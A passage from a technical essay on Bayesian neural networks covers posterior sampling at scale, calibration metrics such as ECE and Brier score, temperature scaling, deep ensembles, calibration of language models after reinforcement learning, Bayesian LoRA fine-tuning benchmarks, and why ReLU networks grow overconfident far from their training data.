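Newer samplers usually omit the accept-reject test. Sommer and Rügamer argue that in high dimensions the test rejects so many proposals that it does more harm than good. They think that with small enough steps, a bad starting point and too few samples cause larger errors than the simulation does. In a side experiment that supports their view, Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC without the test at four step sizes and recorded how often the test would have accepted a proposal.

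| Step size | Would have accepted | Log-likelihood on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 72.2% | −0.331 |
| 0.00005 | 46.3% | −0.341 |
| 0.0001 | 22.2% | −0.341 |
| 0.0005 | 12.5% | −0.895 |

Making the steps ten times larger cut the acceptance rate by more than two thirds but barely changed the predictions. The predictions collapsed when the steps were fifty times their original size.

Batch noise is harder to deal with. In *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024) split the training data into random batches, take one step with each, and then repeat the batches in reverse order. The reverse sweep cancels much of the error from the forward sweep. Halving the step size roughly halves the bias with ordinary random batches, but cuts it to a quarter with the two-way sweep. Their proof assumes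 that the energy surface is shaped like a single bowl, which isn't true for a neural network, and they use the method to sample near chosen peaks of the posterior.

*Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) measures the batch noise so that the sampler can account for it. It treats the noise as Gaussian, which is reasonable for large batches. It estimates a separate variance for each weight but leaves out correlations between weights, which would be computationally impractical to estimate in a large network.

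The sampler in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) uses batch noise in place of the artificial noise that other samplers add.

The sampler moves a particle at constant speed, and the gradient and its noise change only the particle's direction. This provably gives the right distribution if the noise is equally strong in every direction, and a biased one if it is not. Real batch noise is very uneven, so the sampler rescales each weight by a running estimate of its noise.

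The sampler was tested on ten-dimensional distributions with known answers. On a Gaussian with correlated noise, the average squared weight was off by 0.71 standard deviations without the rescaling and 0.23 with it, compared with 0.43 for SGLD and 0.01 for a sampler with exact gradients. On a curved, banana-shaped distribution with correlated noise, the rescaled version was hardly better than SGLD. The bias is smaller with the rescaling but remains even in ten dimensions.

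### Sampling at about the cost of training

These samplers also save time by first training a network in the ordinary way and then starting a chain from its weights, so the chain does not have to find a good region by itself. Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling from such a warm start takes roughly as long as the training did, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. In one of their comparisons, they used a small regression task and a network with only three hidden layers of 16 units. An ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single chain of 1,000 samples, and took longer to run.

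They also collected results from larger networks. Log predictive density is the average log probability of the true label, so higher is better, and log loss is its negative.

| Network | Weights | Data | Measure | Without sampling | With sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | CIFAR-10 | Log predictive density | −0.30 (deep ensemble) | −0.26 |
| | | | Accuracy | 90% | 91% |
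| Vision transformer | 22 million | Imagenette | Log predictive density | −0.99 (deep ensemble) | −0.77 |
| | | | Accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | CIFAR-10 | Log loss | 0.56 (weight averaging) | 0.31 |
| | | | Calibration error | 0.014 (weight averaging) | 0.005 |

Sampling raised the typical probability of the correct label by about 4%, 25% and 28% in the three networks, while accuracy barely changed in the two cases that report it. The 73-million-weight result is the most impressive, but it compares sampling with weight averaging, which combines weights from one training run into a single network and is easier to beat than an ensemble. Sommer and Rügamer credit this result to Paulin and colleagues, who list clothing, celebrity faces and chest X-rays as their image data, not CIFAR-10, so the row needs checking. Advocates of sampling also selected all three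 examples, and the first two come from their own sampler.

The claim that sampling takes about as much compute as training applies to each chain. Sommer and colleagues start ten chains from ten separately trained networks in their regression experiments. If each chain takes as much compute as its training run, the total is equivalent to 20 training runs, twice the compute of an ensemble of ten. This is still far less than the HMC study used, which was equivalent to 120,000 training runs.

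A warm start has a less obvious drawback when every chain stays near the network it started from. The average then gives each neighbourhood equal weight, whereas the posterior weights each one by the probability it contains. Suppose one neighbourhood holds nine times as much probability as another, and their predictions for "cat" are 0.99 and 0.01. The posterior average is 0.89, but averaging two equally long chains gives 0.5. Correcting this requires the integral of likelihood times prior over each neighbourhood, which is that neighbourhood's share of the normalising constant. Samples from chains that stay put give little information about these integrals, which would be unnecessary if the chains crossed freely between neighbourhoods.

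Good predictions do not prove that a sampler is drawing from the posterior, because a method that ignores posterior probability can also produce a useful collection of networks. Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025), in *Walking on the Fiber*, start many copies of a trained network at its MAP estimate and give each a random direction. They repeatedly push each copy a short way in its direction, then take a few gradient steps to bring the loss back down. They report better calibrated uncertainty than Gaussian approximations give. But the method has no accept-or-reject test and no noise matched to the posterior, so nothing makes the copies appear in proportion to their posterior probability.

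### The cost of prediction and the gap to large models

A sampled network takes a lot of computation to use as well as to train, because every stored weight setting has to process each new input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction with recent Bayesian networks can take up to 1,000 times as long as with an ordinary network, even with the work spread over several processors. Storing 1,000 samples of the 73-million-weight network takes about 290 gigabytes at four bytes per weight.

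They recommend saving nearly all the samples, since disk space is cheap, and then compressing them into a small set that predicts about as well. The usual shortcut is to keep every tenth or hundredth sample, which discards information without checking how useful it was. They regard compression as one of the field's main unsolved problems, so the claim that sampling has become computationally practical does not yet apply to prediction.

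Critics object that practitioners can never know whether a chain has converged. Sommer and Rügamer accept this and call sampling an approximate method like the others. They defend it on the grounds that it often predicts better than approximations that force the posterior into a simple shape. That is a reasonable case for using these samplers, but it means giving up the claim that their output shows what the true posterior is like.

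Another objection is that nobody could store many copies of a model the size of GPT-5. One reply is that any organisation able to train such a model can afford to store copies of it. But averaging the predictions of 100 copies would take 100 times the computation for every word, and for a model with hundreds of millions of users that would cost far more than the storage.

A model with a trillion weights would also be far larger than those in present experiments, about 14,000 times the size of the 73-million-weight network. For such models, Sommer and Rügamer suggest sampling only a small part, such as the adapters that developers add when they fine-tune a model. One experiment with Llama 3 sampled 218 million of its 8 billion weights. With this approach, the average accounts for uncertainty about the sampled weights and treats the rest as known. Sommer and Rügamer concede that the benefit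 is unclear for open-ended writing, and expect more from tasks with a definite answer, such as sorting medical cases by urgency.

### Testing whether the samples are representative

Sommer and Rügamer consider both usual kinds of diagnostic unsatisfactory, so running them more would not settle whether the posterior can be sampled well enough. Checks on the weights are uninformative because many weight settings compute the same function, and checks on the predictions can give chains better scores for being alike.

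Simulated data would give a stricter test. A researcher would draw a weight setting from the prior, use it to generate labels for a set of images, and run the sampler on those labels. If the sampler is correct, the weights that generated the labels are statistically indistinguishable from its samples. With 99 independent samples, the original weights' prediction for a new image should therefore be equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the predictions are ranked. If that prediction ranks near the top or bottom too often over many repetitions, the samples are too narrowly spread. This test would catch chains that agree with one another but are all wrong, although a sampler could pass on simulated labels and still fail on real photographs.

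Warm-started samplers could be tested on real data using small networks. Yallup's particle methods, which estimated the normalising constant for classifiers with up to 1,280 weights, also produce weighted samples. Running a warm-started sampler on the same classifiers and comparing its predictions with those from the weighted samples would show how much it loses by counting its starting points equally.

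For larger networks, the most informative experiment would start chains from three kinds of points: random weights, networks trained with SGD, and networks deliberately trained to fit the training set but do badly on new images. If the critics are right that such bad solutions occupy very little of the posterior, a working sampler should leave them and rarely return, and chains from all three starts should give the same predictions. If the predictions keep differing, the starting points are still determining the average, and the sampler's output is closer to an improved deep ensemble than to samples from the posterior.

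## How much calibration is lost on familiar data and what restores it

Even a perfect sampler would be worth using only if averaging over weights did something that a method needing less compute could not. People most often hope that averaging will reduce overconfidence, but it is not obvious that maximising causes overconfidence on data like the training data. In the one-weight network, the MAP estimate gave 0.71 and the posterior average 0.69 where the data lay, and the two differed much only far from the data. A real network can be overconfident on familiar images for another reason, such as having memorised its training set. In that case, correcting its outputs might work as well as averaging.

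### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts test predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the predicted class. It then takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin and weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images.

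| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.08. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that ECE values depend on the choice of bins. If all 1,000 images go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.85 and the accuracy is 0.79. The ECE falls to 0.06 because underconfidence on the first 200 images now cancels some of the overconfidence on the rest.

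The estimate is also biased, because the accuracy in a bin with few predictions differs from the confidence by chance. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 500 predictions spread evenly over ten bins between 0.5 and 1, chance alone gives an ECE of about 0.04.

A classifier can also get an ECE near zero by giving every prediction a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, which tells the user nothing about which answers to trust. The Brier score does not reward this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For predictions with confidence c and accuracy a, it equals

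(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term measures miscalibration, and the second is small when the classifier's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A classifier that always states a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Another classifier has the same accuracy but states 0.95 on half the images, where it is right 99% of the time, and 0.65 on the other half, where it is right 61% of the time. It has a worse ECE, 0.04, but a better Brier score, about 0.13.

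Cross-entropy depends on both how well a model separates the classes and how well calibrated it is. Maroñas, Paredes and Ramos (2019) point out in *Calibration of Deep Probabilistic Models with Decoupled Bayesian Neural Networks* that training can therefore lower the loss by separating the classes better while calibration gets worse.

### Temperature scaling

The best-known evidence of overconfidence is in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). It found that the image classifiers of the time had become less well calibrated as their error rates fell, and that network size, normalisation and regularisation all strongly affected calibration.

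Guo and colleagues also found that a very simple repair was often the most effective. A classifier computes a raw score z_k for each class k, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number τ:

p_k = exp(z_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

One chooses the temperature τ that minimises cross-entropy on held-out examples, keeping the network's weights fixed. This temperature acts on one network's outputs and is unrelated to a cold posterior's temperature. With two classes and τ = 2, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.55. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy cannot change. Platt scaling, an older method for two classes, also fits an offset.

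The success of a single divisor suggests that the overconfidence did not come from images on which plausible weight settings disagree. If it had, those images would have needed a large correction and the others a small one, which one divisor could not supply. However, ECE pools all images with the same confidence, so it would not show whether the correction went to the right ones.

Later image models do not follow the trend that Guo and colleagues reported. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found no general tendency for recent or more accurate models to be worse calibrated. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not rely on convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the differences between families, which suggested that architecture also mattered. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*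 (2023) quotes the study's finding that the newest architectures remained better calibrated even after temperature scaling. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current vision models are often underconfident on familiar data. ConvNeXt was worse calibrated on this data than the vision transformer, but temperature scaling corrected most of the error.

I think these results count against maximising as the main cause of miscalibration on familiar images. Ordinary training gave each of these networks a single weight setting, yet some are overconfident, some well calibrated and some underconfident. Large training sets could explain the good calibration, because they narrow the posterior and so less is lost by keeping only its peak, but they don't explain the underconfidence. Averaging would tend to make underconfidence worse, since an average prediction is never more confident than the predictions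 in it are on average. The training recipe is a likelier cause. For example, many image models are trained with label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with something like 0.9 and so teaches the network to make less confident predictions.

### Deep ensembles

The members of a deep ensemble use the same approximate MAP training as a single network, each with its own random initialisation and order of examples, so no new algorithm is needed. An ensemble of M networks needs M times the compute for training and prediction, and M times the storage.

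The members of an ensemble are not samples from the posterior. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, write that an ensemble samples from the true posterior "in principle", but the procedure does not ensure this. An optimiser moves towards a peak and stops there, whatever the peak's width, and the share of runs that reach a peak need not match the probability around it. The posterior of the one-weight network, for example, has one peak, so every member of an ensemble trained to convergence would end at w ≈ 0.88. At x = 10 the ensemble would give a positive label a probability of 0.9998, as a single network does, while the posterior average gives 0.87.

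An ensemble's effect on calibration depends on how well calibrated its members are. Suppose the members are right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 0.90, and their disagreements lower the confidence of the average to 0.84. If averaging also raises accuracy to 82%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from ten points to two. If the members had been calibrated, with a confidence of 0.80, the same disagreements might lower it to 0.74 and leave the ensemble eight points underconfident. An ensemble can correct overconfidence by lowering all the confidences, as τ = 2 can. Unlike temperature scaling, it can also raise accuracy and lower confidence on the inputs that warrant it.

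Few studies have compared averaging with recalibration directly. Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty*, compared them on 20 small tables of medical, financial and other data, using networks with two hidden layers of four units. They averaged some networks over a Gaussian approximation to the posterior under a flat prior, and corrected the outputs of ordinary networks by Platt scaling and two more flexible methods. They describe the Bayesian networks as competitive. The corrected networks used about 20% more data because they needed a separate calibration set, so averaging has an advantage when labels are scarce.

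Maroñas and colleagues combined the two approaches by keeping a trained image classifier fixed and training a small Bayesian neural network to correct its logits. On standard image benchmarks, this gave better calibration than temperature scaling, which is evidence that a single number is sometimes too simple a correction. The method averages over the weights of the correction network but not those of the classifier, so the result gives little evidence about what the classifier lost by keeping one weight setting.

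### Language models trained to predict text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The first stage of its training minimises cross-entropy on a huge body of text and produces what researchers call a base model. A base model's next-token probabilities are usually well calibrated, but users care about whole answers, each of which the model can phrase in many ways.

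In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) study a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer. They ask the model the same question many times and group the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The model's prediction is the most common answer, and its confidence is the share of replies that give it. The model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

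Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument of Błasiok and colleagues that a simple adjustment can lower the loss of a miscalibrated predictor. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Its confidence falls to 60% if the probability of every reply in the top group is multiplied by about 0.64 and the total is rescaled to one. This lowers the expected loss by 0.023 nats per question and leaves the relative probabilities of different phrasings unchanged. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, with a factor that may depend on the confidence, lowers its loss.

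The proof does not show that real models have made all such reductions. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely it has to change the probability of its first token, before it has written an answer. It can do that only if it can already estimate how often it will answer "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjustment takes little extra computation when this estimate is available, and they assume that pretraining finds adjustments that are easy to learn. They therefore expected base models to be calibrated when answering directly, but had no reason to expect it after reinforcement learning, or when a model reasons at length and cannot predict its answer in advance.

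More than 650 experiments tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, with 50 replies to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with under a billion weights, and calibration did not improve with size. Although maximising leaves these models with a single setting of the weights, they have lost little calibration on familiar questions.

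Written reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. Suppose, for example, that the right answer appears in 60% of a model's replies to every problem. The most common answer is then correct 100% of the time, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. As a more direct test of the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-on modules to predict a model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. The models whose distributions were easy to predict were also better calibrated.

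### Reinforcement learning changes the objective

Companies usually train a base model further before releasing it as a product, often with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of replies that earn a high reward. Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy on example conversations were better calibrated than a third version, which had also been trained with direct preference optimisation. This method learns from preferences between pairs of replies and does not use a proper loss.

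The new objective is enough to explain overconfidence. Suppose the evidence supports answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. A model that gives A with probability q earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) on average, which is highest at q = 1. The best policy is always to answer A, although A is right only 70% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The best policy is then

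q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where p(y) is the original probability of answer y and r(y) is its expected reward. With p equal to 0.7 and 0.3 and β = 0.1, the probability of A rises to 0.992.

This loss of calibration comes from the change of objective, not from MAP estimation. The new objective rewards a model for reporting nearly 1 where cross-entropy would reward it for reporting 0.7. Averaging over weight settings would not restore the 0.7, because every setting that does well on the new objective gives A almost every time.

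Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The average probability per token rose for both right and wrong solutions, and the gap between them narrowed, so probability became a poorer guide to which solutions were right. A bonus for varied output reduced this effect, and a penalty on variety made it worse. Unlike ECE, this measure does not compare confidence with accuracy.

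Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers and for sounding certain. After 750 training steps, its expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 multiple-choice questions had risen from 0.097 to 0.103, a change far from statistically significant. A more flexible version of temperature scaling, which fits a full matrix to the log probabilities, then cut the ECE of the original and retrained models by 40% to 64%, using 200 held-out questions.

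There is little evidence about how well current products are calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense read the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some.

### Bayesian fine-tuning on small data sets

Fine-tuning a language model on a few hundred or a few thousand labelled questions is a cleaner test of what is lost by maximising the posterior. The loss is still cross-entropy, the data is not augmented, and there are so few examples that many settings of the new weights should fit them. Overconfidence is also severe. In the benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues, a model was fine-tuned on 640 questions from WinoGrande, where it must choose which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Accuracy rose from 51% to 76%, but log loss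 also rose, from 1.66 to 2.61, because the model became nearly certain of its wrong answers.

Most of this work uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a product BA of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million. A Bayesian version puts a posterior over the adapter's weights and treats the original weights as known.

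The linearised Laplace method starts from an adapter θ̂ that ordinary training has already produced. It fits a Gaussian there, with covariance

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

where F is an approximation to the curvature of the loss and λ is one over the prior variance. It then treats the logits as linear in the adapter's weights:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ̂) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

Here J(x) contains the slope of each logit with respect to each adapter weight. Since θ is Gaussian and the approximation is linear, the logits for x are Gaussian, with mean f(x, θ̂) and covariance J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ. The method draws logits from this distribution, turns each draw into probabilities and averages them, without running the network again for each draw.

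With two classes, this average is close to temperature scaling. If the difference between the logits has mean m and variance s², the averaged probability is approximately

σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

So averaging divides the logit difference by a number of at least 1, as temperature scaling does with τ > 1. With s² = 9, the divisor is about 2.1, and a confidence of 0.99 falls to about 0.9. The divisor in the Laplace method depends on the input, because s² does. If s² is similar for most familiar questions, a single fitted τ can have nearly the same effect. The methods should differ more when s² varies widely between inputs.

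*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the distribution during training. Learned projections generate each of the matrices A and B from its own random 9 by 9 matrix, and the method averages the predictions of four draws. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as with ordinary LoRA, and prediction about 2.8 times as long. The paper reports ECE reductions of up to 84% and tests models with 7 to 30 billion weights. The table gives its ECE results for Llama-2-7B. BLoB, another method that learns the distribution during training, fits an independent Gaussian to each entry of A.

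| | WinoGrande, small | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | WinoGrande, medium | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter (MAP) | 0.308 | 0.261 | 0.089 | 0.249 | 0.098 | 0.074 |
| MAP, temperature-scaled | 0.128 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0.025 |
| Laplace | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| BLoB | 0.094 | 0.096 | 0.036 | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.049 | 0.092 | 0.053 | 0.030 | 0.057 | 0.021 |

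The 84% reduction, from 0.308 to 0.049, was measured on the small WinoGrande set against a MAP adapter without temperature scaling. Against the scaled adapter, the reduction is 62%. On the two ARC sets, which contain school science questions, the scaled adapter is better calibrated than Bayesian-LoRA. The larger models also gained less. On mathematics problems, ECE fell by 52% for a model with 14 billion weights and by 29% for one with 30 billion, though temperature scaling hardly helped either.

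The result behind the 84% looks even weaker on log loss. Bayesian-LoRA scores 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving each of the two options a probability of 0.5 every time. Temperature scaling scores 0.68, which is also poor, since an adapter that is right 67% of the time could score 0.63 by assigning its chosen answer a probability of 0.67 on every question.

Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which reduces confidence without any averaging. One of their checks suggests that it was not the main cause of the improved calibration. When they shrank the random variation in their method almost to nothing, ECE on OpenBookQA rose from 0.057 to 0.098, the same as for ordinary LoRA. But the variation is present during training as well as prediction, and it raised accuracy from 78% to 82%, so some of the gain may come from finding better weights rather than averaging over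 them.

### A benchmark with a temperature-scaled baseline

Samplawski and colleagues compared nine methods on the Qwen3 family of models, using ten draws or ten ensemble members for methods that need several. They trained their single adapter without weight decay, but adding some made almost no difference. These are their results on ARC-Challenge for models with 0.6 and 8 billion weights.

| | ECE, 0.6B | Log loss, 0.6B | ECE, 8B | Log loss, 8B |
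|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 0.363 | 3.96 | 0.079 | 0.83 |
| Single adapter, temperature-scaled | 0.084 | 1.06 | 0.028 | 0.28 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.245 | 2.53 | 0.065 | 0.64 |
| Laplace | 0.057 | 1.03 | 0.429 | 0.85 |
| BLoB | 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.030 | 0.26 |

Temperature scaling removed 77% of the smaller model's ECE and 65% of the larger one's. The ensemble removed 33% and 18%, and needed ten times as much training. BLoB had a slightly lower log loss than the temperature-scaled adapter on both models. The Laplace method worked on the smaller model but failed on the larger one, where it was right 88% of the time with an average confidence of about 0.45. It did much better in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, so the failure probably comes from the way the approximation was set up in the benchmark.

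The benchmark varied the number of training questions on WinoGrande. These are the log losses for the model with 4 billion weights. The last row is calculated from the single adapter's test accuracy.

| Training questions | 160 | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 3.43 | 2.79 | 1.24 | 0.47 |
| Single adapter, temperature-scaled | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Ensemble of ten | 2.86 | 1.81 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
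| Laplace | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Single adapter, stating its overall accuracy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The comparison is unfair to temperature scaling, which the Bayesian methods appear to beat from 640 training questions upwards. With 10,234 training questions, scaling made the log loss slightly worse. A well-fitted τ should not do that, because τ = 1 leaves the network unchanged and the benchmark had about 30,000 questions to fit τ on. Those questions came from the largest WinoGrande training set and are probably easier than the test questions, so the fitted τ was too small. But the 30,000 labels also gave temperature scaling an unrealistic advantage, since someone with only 160 labelled questions for training would not have them.

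Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian fine-tuning helps most when data are scarce, because the results of all the methods converge as the training set grows. This would be expected if the posterior narrows with more data. But they trained for 5,000 steps of four questions each regardless of the set's size, which is 125 passes through the smallest set and about two through the largest. The single adapter's overconfidence may have fallen on larger sets because it had less opportunity to memorise them.

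They recommend collecting a validation set and using temperature scaling for anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier. They found a stronger case for using Bayesian methods to choose which examples to label. In that experiment, a model had to match plots to equations, starting with ten labelled plots and gaining ten more each round. The Bayesian methods, apart from Laplace, reached a lower log loss than the single adapters. But the two groups also selected examples differently. The Bayesian methods chose examples on which their draws disagreed, while the single adapters chose those with the most uncertain predictions. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from choosing better examples and how much from predicting better with a small training set.

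### Separating averaging from rescaling

None of these experiments isolates the effect of averaging. Samplawski and colleagues scaled the single adapter but not the ensemble, and Lin and colleagues scaled only MAP. The averaged method could therefore do better because it averages or because it happens to lower confidence by the right amount, and it could do worse because nobody corrected its remaining error.

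A fair test would compare a single network with an average, each with and without temperature scaling. The researcher would fit τ for the average after averaging, since an average of well-calibrated members tends to be underconfident and may need a τ below 1. Both fits should use the same held-out questions, drawn from the same source as the test questions. For an ensemble, the single network should be one of its members. For a method like Bayesian-LoRA, it should be the network at the centre of the learned distribution, so that the single network and the average both include any benefit from random variation during training.

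The main measure should be log loss or the Brier score, because ECE cannot show whether a model is less confident on the questions it is more likely to get wrong. An ensemble's log loss cannot exceed the average log loss of its members, because the logarithm of an average probability is never below the average of the logarithms. The important questions are how much of this advantage remains once the ensemble and the single network each have their own τ, and whether one larger network with the same total compute would do as well.

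One published result suggests that an ensemble would keep some advantage over a single adapter even after the adapter is scaled. On OpenBookQA, with the 14-billion-weight model, the benchmark's unscaled ensemble had a log loss of 0.131, against 0.158 for the scaled single adapter and 0.281 for the unscaled one. The ensemble was also more accurate, at 95.7% against 94.6%, but the test set has only 500 questions, so that difference is five or six answers.

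## Confidence on inputs unlike the training data

Temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by a fitted constant, corrects much of a single network's overconfidence on inputs like its training data, because one constant suits most of them. Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs is harder to correct because there are no labelled examples of them to fit the constant on. A ReLU network can also assign a probability close to 1 to one class for inputs that resemble nothing in its training data, and dividing the logits by a constant does not prevent this.

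### Why ReLU networks become certain far from their data

A ReLU unit outputs either zero or its own input. As long as no unit switches between these two states, every layer is a linear map plus a constant, and so is the whole network. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits are

f(x) = Vx + a

where the matrix V and the vector a belong to that region.

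Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what happens when an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number δ. The regions are convex, so a straight line from the origin through x cannot leave a region and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

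δ(V_k − V_j)·x + a_k − a_j

The term δV_k·x grows in proportion to δ, while the rest of the logit is constant. The class with the largest V_k·x therefore gains a growing lead over the others, and its softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical, and it holds for almost every direction x, except where classes tie exactly for the largest V_k·x.

Dividing the logits by a temperature τ slows this growth but does not stop it. Hein and colleagues add that no method can identify these inputs from the network's outputs alone.

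Maximising the posterior does not by itself make a network overconfident far from the training data. A radial basis function network, whose outputs are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probability far from the data, even with a single setting of its weights. The theorem that ReLU networks become highly confident far from the data does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. For inputs within that range, Hein and colleagues trained ReLU networks to give all classes equal probability on noise images, searching around each one for the most confident prediction nearby. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets, with similar test error on the original task and without averaging over weights.

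### Gaussian weights give a limit below one

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, kept the ReLU network and put a Gaussian distribution over its weights. In the simplest version, only the last layer gets one. Let φ be the vector of features that reaches the last layer, and let that layer's weights have mean μ (the MAP estimate) and covariance Σ. With two classes, the log-odds are then Gaussian with mean m = μ·φ and variance s² = φᵀΣφ. If the network has no bias terms, multiplying the input by δ multiplies every feature by δ. The mean becomes δm and the standard deviation δs. By the approximation given earlier for the Laplace method, the averaged probability is then

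σ(δm / √(1 + πδ²s²/8)) → σ(m / (s√(π/8))) as δ grows

The numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to δ, so their ratio approaches a constant. This can also be shown without the approximation. Very far from the training data, nearly every weight setting gives a probability close to 0 or 1, so the average approaches the share of settings that favour the positive class. In the one-weight network, that share was 88%, and the average was already 0.87 at x = 10.

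The following table shows the probability of the favoured class for m = 1 and s = 1.

| Input multiplied by | MAP | MAP with τ = 2 | Gaussian average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.83 |

The averaged confidence still rises with distance, but it levels off.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with biases and for Gaussians over all the layers. With a Gaussian over the last layer only, the limit is at most

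σ(|μ| / √(πλ/8))

where λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. This bound can be very loose. If |μ| = 5 and λ = 0.01, it differs from 1 only in the thirty-fifth decimal place.

The averaging never changes the sign of m, so in the two-class case the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

They also tested networks with more than two classes, which the theorem does not cover. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. AUROC is the detection score used earlier, where guessing scores 0.5. Every pixel in the noise images is multiplied by 2,000.

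| | MAP | Temperature-scaled | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence on CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| AUROC, house numbers | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.964 |
| AUROC, photographs of scenes | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| AUROC, scaled noise | 0.109 | 0.100 | 1.000 |

The Gaussian improves detection of scaled noise from almost complete failure to perfect. On real photographs the improvement is under one percentage point, and temperature scaling alone provides between a third and a half of it. But when the network was trained on handwritten digits, the last-layer method failed on scaled noise, with an average confidence of 99.9% and an AUROC of 0.096. In the same test, a Laplace approximation over all the layers that included some correlations between weights had an AUROC of 0.973.

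A larger prior variance lowers confidence far from the training data, but also on familiar images. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the variance partly by rewarding low confidence on unscaled noise images, which gave their method information that the MAP and temperature-scaled networks lacked.

### Making uncertainty grow faster than the prediction

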